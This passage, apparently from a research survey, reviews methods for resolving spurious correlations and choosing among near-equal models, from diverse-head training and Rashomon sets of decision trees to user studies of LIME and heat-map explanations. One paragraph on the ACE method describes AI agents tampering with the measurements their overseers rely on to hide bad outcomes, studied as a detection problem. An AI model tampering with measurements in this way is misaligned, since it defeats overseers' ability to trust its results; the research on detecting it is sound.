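*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for concept extrapolation that also addresses the problem of the spurious ratio. The developer sets a minimum mix rate, and the heads have to disagree only on that share of the pictures, rather than on all or half of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures and the heads must disagree on at least 10% of them. The program finds the 50 pictures on which head 1 is most likely to answer "cow" while head 2 answers "camel", and the 50 on which the reverse is most likely. It trains the heads to be more confident in those answers, then repeats the search with the updated heads. This makes small initial differences grow, but the heads can still give the same answer on other pictures, such as a cow on grass.

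Across six datasets with a perfect spurious feature, ACE with a minimum mix rate of 10% did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the true mix rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did better when the true rate was 50% or more, but poorly when the true rate was lower. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, ACE's worst-group accuracy was 70.9% with the 50% setting and 53.9% with the 10% setting, compared with 67.7% for DivDis. Changing ACE's setting therefore made a much larger difference (17 points) than switching from its better setting to DivDis (3.2 points).

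Daniels and colleagues suggest finding the right minimum by raising it until the loss on held-out data jumps. This worked well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones, but they chose the threshold for a "jump" knowing the correct answers. They also acknowledge that heads can learn to disagree based on irrelevant features.

They applied ACE to a problem in overseeing AI agents. To hide a bad outcome, an agent may tamper with the measurements its overseers rely on. If the labelled examples contain no tampering, "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fit them equally well. ACE trains a separate classifier for each. Tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, so the developer can decide in advance which classifier should answer "bad" when the two disagree, and nobody has to choose between them afterwards.

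Daniels and colleagues scored the methods by how often they ranked a real success above a faked one. The best existing method scored 0.985 and 0.961 on two datasets. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the first and scored lower on the second, though it did not use the untrusted measurements available to the other method.

### Blending the candidates

A user's preferences may lie between the candidates. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads and adjust how much each one counts. They apply this method, HyRe, to reward models. The user supplies a few pairs of answers and marks the better one in each pair. If head $k$ gets $L_k$ of these pairs wrong, its weight is

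$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}.$$

Three heads with zero, one and two mistakes get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. A head that makes one unlucky mistake still has some influence, whereas picking only the most accurate head would discard that head entirely.

HyRe keeps its heads different by adding the output of a fixed, random network to each one, rather than by training them to disagree. A hundred heads increased the size of a two-billion-parameter reward model by only 0.03%.

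On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the original two-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. A hundred equally weighted heads scored 87.1%. Reweighting them with one labelled pair for each type of task gave 86.5%, five pairs gave 88.5% and ten gave 89.7%. Five pairs were therefore just enough to recover the accuracy lost by switching to many heads. The best possible weights, calculated from the test answers, gave 93.1%, so ten pairs left much of the heads' useful variety unused.

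Gains were larger on narrower tasks. With an eight-billion-parameter model, ten labelled pairs raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% on a dataset about requests that a model should refuse. Reweighting with HyRe also did less damage to other abilities than fine-tuning did. A model fine-tuned to prefer harmless answers reached 73.3% on harmlessness but fell to 32.1% on helpfulness, while HyRe kept 64.2% on helpfulness with a lower harmlessness score of 57.7%.

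Blending has the same limit as picking, because no set of weights can recover behaviour that the heads do not collectively cover. HyRe did no better than equal weights on four datasets where conditions had changed, including one of wildlife pictures. Lee, Williams and colleagues think HyRe helps when people disagree about what is better, but not when the data are of a new kind.

The user of such a system judges only examples and never sees the candidates. This makes the task easier, but the user cannot notice when a heavily weighted head also has some other, unwanted behaviour. Someone could also supply examples that steer the model towards harmful preferences. Since the examples and weights are explicit, an operator can record them and check them later.

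Disagreement between models can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. On unfamiliar pictures, Pagliardini and colleagues' combined models were much less confident than an ordinary ensemble, whose confidence in its answer was often more than 90%. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses disagreement between heads to flag unlabelled examples that belong to none of the known categories.

### Asking for labels

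A developer can ask the user to label examples that would clarify the intended task, instead of offering a choice of models. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, start from a model trained on red squares and blue circles. Labelling one blue square would show whether colour or shape matters, which the training data leave unclear.

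One program fine-tunes a pretrained model on a few labelled examples, gets labels for the unlabelled examples the model is least confident about, and trains it again. On Waterbirds, it picked pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water far more often than random selection would. It needed only a fifth as many labels to match the final accuracy reached by labelling randomly chosen examples, and with equal numbers of labels its accuracy was 11 points higher.

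The method was 9 points better than random labelling on pictures from wildlife cameras, but only one or two points better on product reviews and on photographs with and without people. Networks without pretraining, which started from random settings, gained nothing from choosing their examples, and some did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that pretrained networks already represent the type of bird and the background separately, which probably helps them identify the unusual combinations.

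The approach works only if the unlabelled collection contains informative examples. Tamkin and colleagues took the labels from existing datasets, so they did not measure how many mistakes users would make when labelling such unusual pictures. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) continues this line of research.

If no informative picture exists, a program can make one. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) generates altered pictures that let a person explore where a classifier changes its answer and then correct the classifier. The method improved results on five datasets, including an industrial one, and helped most when there were few examples and the spurious feature was strong.

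### Fixing the model without a choice

When the training data contain some exceptions to the spurious pattern, a program may be able to find them by itself. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies the same small disturbance to every training picture and checks which of the model's answers change. The answers for exceptions change far more often, because the model has fitted them one by one instead of by a shared rule. Giving these pictures more influence in training raised worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% without background labels, compared with 85.8% when labels were used. The method cannot help if the training data contain no exceptions, for example if every cow stands on grass.

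A developer who suspects that a model relies on the background can also deal with that case. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) trains a second network to separate objects from their surroundings, fill in the gaps, and paste the objects onto other backgrounds. This takes a few hundred pictures on which someone has marked the object, and it works even when the training data contain no exceptions. It did better than earlier methods on several datasets with spurious backgrounds. A herder could get a working cow detector this way without comparing candidates, provided the background is the problem. If every cow in the training pictures also wore a yellow ear tag, the tag would be pasted along with the cow, and the detector could still rely on it.

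## Listing all near-equal models for tabular data

When data come in rows and columns, as credit records do, a developer may not need to train models to make different predictions. If the models are small enough, a program can list every one that scores close to the best, and users can search the list for one that suits them. Rudin and colleagues make the strongest case for this approach.

### The case for a full list

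Their main example is the loan data on which seven kinds of model scored between 70% and 74%. The table covers four of them and gives the percentage by which each model's loss rises when a program shuffles one of three facts about the borrowers among them. A large rise means the model relies on that fact.

| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
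|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The four models' accuracies are within 1.5 points of each other, and each model's accuracy varied by about two points across test samples. But the boosted trees depend mostly on the outside risk estimate, which the additive model hardly uses. A lender that may lose access to that estimate has a good reason to prefer the additive model, but can't learn this from the accuracy scores.

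Rudin and colleagues say that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they get, because they can see its flaws. The researchers base this on their own experience, not on an experiment. Suppose a loan officer notices that a model rates borrowers with more missed payments as safer. Normally a specialist has to turn the objection into a mathematical constraint and retrain the model, and the officer may then find another flaw. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck. With a full list of near-equal models, a program can drop those that break the officer's rule, even if the officer thought of the rule only after seeing some models.

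They also explain why such lists are often long. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on chance, so complex models tend to fit accidents in the training data. Developers then switch to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those score close to the best. On the loan data, a decision tree with only seven possible endings reached about 72%. If the outcome follows exactly from a complicated rule, the list can be very short, leaving the user little choice.

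### How TreeFARMS lists decision trees

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower has missed a payment, and each path of answers ends in a prediction. With 20 yes-or-no features and at most four questions per path, there are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible trees, far too many to test one by one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented TreeFARMS, the first program to find all the good trees.

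TreeFARMS scores a tree $t$ by

$$\text{Obj}(t) = \ell(t) + \lambda H_t,$$

where $\ell(t)$ is the share of training examples that the tree gets wrong, $H_t$ is its number of leaves, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each leaf. Lower scores are better. If $t^*$ is the best tree, the list contains every tree with

$$\text{Obj}(t) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\text{Obj}(t^*).$$

Suppose the best tree for 1,000 borrowers has five leaves and makes 250 mistakes. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it scores 0.30, and with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the limit is 0.315. A tree with four leaves and 270 mistakes scores 0.31, so it is listed. A tree with eight leaves and 240 mistakes scores 0.32, so it is left out, although it makes the fewest mistakes of the three. The developer's choice of $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ therefore rules out some trees before the user sees the list.

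The program saves time by rejecting unfinished trees. Suppose a partly built tree has nine leaves, and the leaves it will not split further contain 230 mistakes. Even if the rest of the tree made no mistakes, the tree would score at least 0.32, which is too high to qualify. More splits would only add leaves, so the program rejects every tree that could grow from this one at once. It also counts mistakes that no tree can avoid. If two borrowers have identical records and only one defaulted, every tree misjudges one of them.

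Xin and colleagues compared TreeFARMS with four other ways of producing many trees. Three repeatedly trained trees on different parts of the data, and the fourth drew trees at random from a probability distribution that favours trees fitting the data well. On one standard dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds, while the random draws produced 488 different trees and the other three methods about 20,000 each. Most of the trees these four methods found across the test datasets scored too badly to count as near-equal. Repeated training or random drawing therefore gives a user only a tiny fraction of the near-equal trees available.

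A full list also remains useful if the user later distrusts some of the data. Xin and colleagues prove that the list contains the best tree for the data without $k$ of the $n$ records whenever

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{2k}{n\,\text{Obj}(t^*)}.$$

In the example, the lender could discard any seven borrowers and still find the new best tree on the old list.

### Newer programs and other kinds of model

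TreeFARMS can need a lot of memory. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that lists trees from best to worst, so the user can stop it after any number of trees.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, a program that gives up the guarantee of a complete list to run faster. For each question that could come next in a tree, PRAXIS quickly builds a good subtree for each answer, and drops the question if the result scores over the limit. It can miss a valid tree when this quick method fails to find a better way to finish. But in tests against complete lists, it found at least 98% of the trees on average for every dataset. It took 0.09 seconds on a dataset that took TreeFARMS 65 seconds. On customer records with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took more than 34 hours.

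All three programs require yes-or-no features, so the developer first has to replace a number such as income with a few cut-off points. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removed this step with a program that can consider every cut-off. If moving a cut-off sends eight borrowers down the other branch, the number of mistakes can fall by at most eight. So if the best tree with the original cut-off is ten mistakes over the limit, the program can skip the new one without testing it. In the paper's experiments, using a few coarse cut-offs could hide many good trees and even important features. For example, someone who wants a rule that changes at the legal retirement age can't pick one if the developer offered only 30, 45 and 60 as cut-offs.

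Rudin and colleagues describe similar methods for two other kinds of model. Additive models add up a separate contribution from each feature, so a user can inspect each contribution as a curve. The numbers in these models vary continuously, so the models can't all be listed, but a program can map the region around the best model and draw examples from it. Scoring systems, which are popular in medicine and criminal justice, assign a small whole number of points to each fact. A program called FasterRisk finds many accurate scoring systems.

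### Displaying the list to users

A list of a thousand decision trees is of little use without a way to search it. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) displays 1,365 trees that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend within two years. The trees were fitted to COMPAS, a much-studied set of records from Florida. The display consists of rings. Each segment of the inner ring stands for the first question in some of the trees, and its width shows how many trees start with that question. Clicking on a segment leaves only those trees, and the next ring shows their second questions. Users can also filter the trees by accuracy, size or features, and open several side by side.

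More than half of the 1,365 trees split first on earlier crimes, and all of them use that information. Only 33 use neither age nor sex. A court that objects to using both could find those 33 in seconds, but leaving out a feature doesn't guarantee equal results, because the number of earlier crimes may vary with age and sex.

The TimberTrek paper illustrates the tool with two invented users but does not test it on real ones. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) goes slightly further. Its display shows each model as a coloured dot, positioned by two measures the user chooses, and five experts compared it with their usual numerical methods. They praised the display, but Jin collected only their comments and did not measure whether they chose better models.

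Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test with users, reported in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*. They trained 92 additive models of similar accuracy to predict demand for rental bikes. The models differed in which features they used, how detailed their curves were, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. The 108 participants played managers of a bike company. For one group, a program tried different models on each person and used their responses to choose which to show next. The other group got no personalised models.

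The program selected different models for different people, but personalisation did not significantly improve participants' insights from the models or their self-reported understanding of them. Both groups reported good understanding, which left little room for improvement. The program also chose partly at random, so some of the variety could have arisen even if everyone had the same preferences. Participants never saw a list of the 92 models to choose from, so the experiment tests automatic matching more than user choice.

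Rudin and colleagues write that people can easily explore hundreds of millions of models if a tool organises them well. Neither Jin nor Rosenberger and colleagues tested anything close to that scale.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lists of near-equal models also matter in law. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. A firm can defend its model as a business necessity, usually by pointing to its accuracy, but it can still be liable if plaintiffs show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose (Jain, Wang and colleagues, *Allocation Multiplicity*, 2025). In some cases, courts have expected the firm itself to make a reasonable search for one.

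If a full list contains an equally accurate tree with a smaller gap between groups, the plaintiffs can use it as their alternative. If it doesn't, the firm can prove that no such tree exists among trees of that size with those features, though the proof doesn't cover additive models. A nearly complete list, like the one PRAXIS produces, is fine for a user who wants a good tree, but it is weaker evidence for the firm because a fairer tree could be among the few that are missing.

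In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. But the order could not repeal the statutes, and the main federal law against job discrimination expressly allows these claims, so rejected applicants can still sue employers themselves.

### When a fairer score is only luck

A model that looks fairer on one sample may not be fairer in use. Suppose a lender has 100 equally accurate models, all of which approve men five percentage points more often than women. It tests them on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and each model approves about half. Each measured gap then has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the fairest-looking model will probably show a gap of less than one point, but its gap in use will still be five points. This is the optimizer's curse again. The effect is weaker if the lender tests all the models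 on the same applicants.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that seemed less discriminatory on training or validation data became more discriminatory in new settings. Rudin and colleagues cite a finding that, on datasets researchers commonly use to study bias, averaging over many resampled training sets already produced a fair model. Some apparent improvements may therefore have come from starting, by chance, with an unusually biased model.

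A firm can also exploit luck. Suppose an auditor accepts any measured gap of up to two points, which gives each of the lender's models about a 9% chance of passing. If the lender tries 20 models, it has about an 85% chance of finding at least one that passes and can be submitted, again assuming independent errors. In 2024 Emily Black and two co-authors named this practice d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that worked.

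Fresh test data are the best remedy. If the auditor tests the submitted model on new applicants, its chance of passing falls back to 9%, however many models the lender tried. Larger samples also help. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, even a lender with 20 attempts would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing by luck. The auditor needs only new applications to compare approval rates, but it must wait to see who repays before it can compare error rates.

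An auditor can also require the firm to record its selection rule before the test, including which models it will consider, how it will measure fairness and how it will break ties. TimberTrek lets users attach a comment to each tree they save, explaining why they chose it. These comments are useful to an auditor but offer less protection, because users can write them after seeing the results.

### When there is a fixed number of places

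Many decisions involve a limited number of places, such as jobs or hospital beds. Suppose ten people, six of them qualified, apply for five places, and a model picks four qualified people and one unqualified one. There are 60 possible selections with that same mix. Jain and colleagues asked how many of these equally good selections a user could reach by choosing among near-equal models.

The researchers simulated a hospital with 250 places in a care programme for 1,000 patients, using partly artificial data modelled on real records. Patients counted as qualified if they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the following year, and 32% did. The researchers produced near-equal models in four ways and gave the places to the patients each model ranked highest. With each method, about 87% of the selected patients were qualified.

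They measured discrimination by dividing the number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients by the number among the selected White patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The table shows averages over 250 simulations.

| What the researchers varied | Near-equal models | Different selections of patients | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
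| Features used | 1,674 | 502 | 1.12 |
| Sample of training data | 997 | 997 | 1.12 |
| Order of training data | 959 | 75 | 1.19 |
| Network weights, after training | 999 | 54 | 1.18 |

A hospital choosing among the 999 models in the last row would effectively have only 54 options. It could not bring the ratio down to 1 in any of the four sets. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients did not get a place under any of the models.

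A selection with as many qualified patients could have had a ratio of 0.86. But Jain and colleagues constructed that selection from the patients' later illnesses, which a hospital can't know in advance, so the comparison exaggerates what a better set of models could achieve. Their explanation for the bias does not depend on hindsight. Among equally sick patients, all the near-equal models gave Black patients lower scores than White patients, so choosing a different one could not remove the bias, and the hospital would need better data.

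A lottery worked about as well as a large set of models. Jain and colleagues used a single model and gave three quarters of the places to the patients it ranked highest. They filled the rest by lottery from the next-ranked patients, with better odds for higher scores. The lowest ratio was 1.11, and the share of qualified patients fell by less than one percentage point.

### Why nobody can list large neural networks

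TreeFARMS works because changes elsewhere in a tree can't fix a mistake in a finished leaf. Neural networks have no such finished parts, since changing one weight can alter every answer, and a later change can undo the effect. Their weights also vary continuously, so there are infinitely many near-equal networks. Many of these give identical answers, since ten neurons in one layer can swap places in 3.6 million ways without changing any answer. Developers can only sample networks, for instance by changing the random seed, and they can't tell what the sample has missed.

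Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, found a partial way round this for networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples, called prototypes. They keep almost the whole network fixed and vary only the last layer, which decides how much each prototype counts. If $w$ is the list of these weights and $w^*$ is the best such list, the near-equal models are approximately those with

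$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*),$$

where $\ell(w^*)$ is the loss of the best model, $\theta$ is the highest loss allowed, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. This region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with the best model at its centre.

A user who thinks a prototype makes no sense can ask for a model without it. The program then looks for the part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If no such part exists, the program reports that removing the prototype would lower accuracy too much. Otherwise it finds a new model within seconds, and may change other weights to compensate. In one case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

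Even the last layer alone can make $H$ too large. A network with 2,000 prototypes and 200 bird species has 400,000 weights in that layer, so $H$ has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own species, which reduces the layer to 2,000 weights and $H$ to four million entries. Starting from a trained network, their program took less than 20 minutes to calculate the ellipsoid in each of 18 tests. Test accuracy did not fall much when they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes.

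The researchers also planted a bias in a bird classifier, and users in a study removed it because it was visible in individual prototypes. But if the fixed part of the network had never learned to tell a bird from its background, no model in the ellipsoid could do so either.

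## Experiments in which people choose classifiers from explanations

A program that shows what each classifier relies on may help a user choose between two with similar scores. In one early experiment, crowd workers usually picked the better of two text classifiers from such explanations, although the worse one had the higher test accuracy. Later experiments with images gave poorer results, especially when participants did not know which flaw to look for.

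### How LIME explains a prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, so people can use it to compare classifiers of quite different kinds.

Suppose a classifier has labelled an email "atheism". The program makes thousands of copies of the email with some of the words removed at random and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then fits a simple formula $g$, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words still present. The weights are those that minimise

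$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for copy $z$, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original. The formula may use only a few words, and these words with their weights are the explanation. If the probability of "atheism" falls from 90% to 55% without the word "Posting" but only to 88% without the word "belief", "Posting" gets a much larger weight.

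For images, the program greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words, which limits what it can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch accounts for that label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

Users have time for only a few explanations, so a second program selects which documents to show. It scores each word by how much it matters across all the documents. Then it adds one document at a time, always the one that brings in the most important words not yet covered.

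### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a well-known collection of online discussions. The word "Posting", which belongs to the email header, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are about atheism. A web page about the method, *LIME*, adds that the word is almost as common in the test posts and just as strongly associated with atheism there, so accuracy on held-out posts cannot reveal whether a classifier relies on this word instead of the posts' content.

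The researchers trained one classifier on the original posts and the other on posts from which they had removed many of the headers, names and similar clues. They then tested both on 819 web pages about each subject.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A program that kept the classifier with the best test score would therefore have kept the worse one.

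The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six documents, with the two classifiers' explanations side by side and limited to six words each. The worker then said which classifier would do better in the real world, and why. There were four conditions with 100 workers each, because the explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one, and the documents were either random or selected to cover the important words.

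Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did better with LIME than with the simpler method, much better with selected documents than with random ones, and best with LIME and selected documents together. A few workers chose for arbitrary reasons, but most said they preferred the classifier that used more meaningful words.

No group chose from the documents alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations added. But Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and still didn't notice its problems.

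A simulation came closer to testing a choice among equally accurate classifiers. The researchers planted ten meaningless features in product reviews and trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user distrusted every planted feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the classifier with fewer suspect predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with selected examples again did best, and selection helped most when the user saw only a few examples. But the simulated user recognised every planted feature it saw, which real users may not do.

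### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately built a bad image classifier. They trained it on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, and it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students and professors who worked in machine learning or its applications. Eight predictions were right, and the other two were a husky on snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky.

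| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations showed the image patches that had led to each prediction, and almost everyone then named the snow. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the same people answered the same questions twice, and being asked again may have made some of them suspicious. Nearly half had also already guessed the flaw from the ten predictions alone, which included both kinds of mistake that could reveal it.

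### Rating a flawed dog classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put people in a position closer to a customer's. They asked 54 participants, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each model, participants saw pictures of four breeds with the predicted breeds and heat maps, then rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

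One model was sound. Another was trained on pictures in which each dog breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a motorway for pugs. A third was trained on random labels, a fourth had a scrambled final layer, and a fifth was applied to breeds it had never seen.

The study used three kinds of heat map. Gradient maps plot each pixel's effect on the model's score, called the input gradient. SmoothGrad averages these maps over many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up these effects as the picture goes from black to its normal brightness. The table shows the average ratings.

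| Heat map | Sound model | Model that relies on background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

For each kind of heat map, most participants said the background model's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected the other defective models far more firmly, with median ratings of 1 or 2 for the model trained on random labels, but they did so because the predicted breeds were wrong. The background model's predictions did not reveal its defect, because the researchers tested it on pictures with the usual backgrounds.

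Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from heat maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions. The ratings are more encouraging for a user choosing between two models. With Gradient or SmoothGrad, participants rated the sound model at least 1.5 points higher on average, while with Integrated Gradients they slightly preferred the flawed one. A user's choice may therefore depend on which type of heat map the developer supplies. The study had no group without heat maps, so some participants may have noticed from the photos alone that every beagle stood in a canyon.

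### Looking for an unknown flaw

A flaw is known if the user already suspects it and can look for it, and unknown if nobody has thought of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this distinction matters in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers for deployment on a scale from 1 to 5. They explicitly warned one group about possible spurious features and gave the other no warning.

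Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV results, influence function results or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept that the user names, such as floppy ears. The user supplies pictures that show the concept, and the program finds how the network represents it internally. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much each one affected the model's performance on a given new picture. The table shows the median ratings.

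| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who used TCAV and received a warning clearly rejected the flawed model. These tools would therefore have done little to protect someone deciding whether to approve a single model.

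A user choosing among several models only needs to rank them, and the explanations may have helped a little with that. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the sound model a median rating one point higher than the flawed one, while unwarned participants without explanations rated both the same. This is weak evidence because medians on a five-point scale are coarse. Warned participants without explanations rated the flawed model higher than the sound one.

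The paper also reports tests without human participants, using photos of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees. The researchers planted a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the planted feature, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class with the planted feature. It switched more than 85% of the time in the flawed models and less than 10% of the time in the sound ones.

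They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the planted feature, using a similarity index on which 1 means the two images are identical. On X-rays of hands, the flawed models' heat maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the planted feature was the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it was the blur. Heat maps can therefore fail to reveal a flaw even when the user is viewing an image that contains the planted feature.

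Explanations can also raise false alarms. On dog pictures with a tag, the maps of sound models scored 0.73 to 0.81 against the ideal map for a flawed model, almost the same as the flawed models' 0.71 to 0.88. A user comparing the two kinds of map would see the tag highlighted in both, and could reject a sound model for a flaw it doesn't have. *Feature salience* (2026), which studied watermarks and lightness in images, likewise concludes that explanations follow how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

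### Why the results differ

Ribeiro and colleagues gave people a flaw that was easier to see than a blurred background. Users can check whether a word is in the explanation, and anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A blurred background is spread over much of the picture, and a user may take it for ordinary photography. In another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, crowd workers marked words for deletion so that the researchers could retrain the worse classifier without them. Of the 200 words that workers marked on average, at least half of the workers agreed on 174.

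The crowd workers also had an easier question than Adebayo and colleagues' participants. They knew that one of two classifiers was better, could be right half the time by guessing, and only had to notice which list of words made more sense. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to decide whether a model was good enough to sell or deploy, which requires knowing what a good heat map looks like. A user choosing from a candidate set is in the crowd workers' position, provided that the set contains a sound model. If all the candidates rely on the background, comparing them will not reveal the problem, and the user faces the harder task of judging whether any of them is good enough.

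The crowd workers were also likely to see the flaw. About one post in five contained "Posting", so six random posts include at least one about three quarters of the time, and the selection program made this even more likely. If only one X-ray in 100 has a hospital tag, six random X-rays include one about 6% of the time. To check for a visible flaw with heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues advise using pictures that contain it and asking for an explanation of the class it goes with, but people can do this only for flaws they have already thought of.

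The crowd workers had no warning about email headers either. They could discover the flaw because the headers appeared in the documents, the explanation displayed them, and the workers knew enough to see that they were irrelevant. In other cases, the hospital tag may not appear in the examples, or the explanation may not display the blur. Users may also lack the knowledge to recognize a flaw, for example if a lay person cannot tell which marks on an X-ray are medically relevant.

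Explanations are therefore least reliable where users most need them. Someone who already suspects that a model relies on hospital tags can test this better by adding a tag to some pictures and counting how many of the model's answers change, as the researchers did to check their own models. This test gives a number, doesn't require interpreting heat maps, and also works for blur.

### Evidence that a program can find

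People might miss a flaw because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because they can't see the trace. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the human with a trained classifier.

For each planted feature, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether its model was flawed. The divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, which suggests that the explanations contain no usable evidence.

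The models sorted simple computer-generated shapes from two standard collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted features were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. The table shows the scores.

| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, dSprites | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Influential training examples, dSprites | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Concepts, dSprites | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
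| Heat maps, 3dshapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training examples, 3dshapes | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts, 3dshapes | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score was above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the heat maps revealed the flaw at least 98% of the time, even for pictures that lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such heat maps that a person could use to detect the flaw. They tested no human participants, but their impression fits the ratings people gave in the 2022 experiment.

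They also criticise the similarity index used in the earlier results. In a test with artificial heat maps, random noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known flaws, while a perfect map scored 1. High values on that index are therefore not very informative by themselves, which weakens the evidence for false alarms. The criticism does not affect the ratings from human participants.

The method is seriously limited as a remedy for unknown flaws, because the classifier learned from 70 models that all had the same flaw as the models in the test. To build such a detector, a developer would have to think of the flaw, plant it in training data and train many models. Having thought of the flaw, the developer could just as well add the feature to some pictures and see whether the model's answers change. The experiment does show that explanations contain more evidence than people extract from them.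 It does not show whether a detector trained on squares and stripes would recognise a different kind of flaw or work on photographs.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

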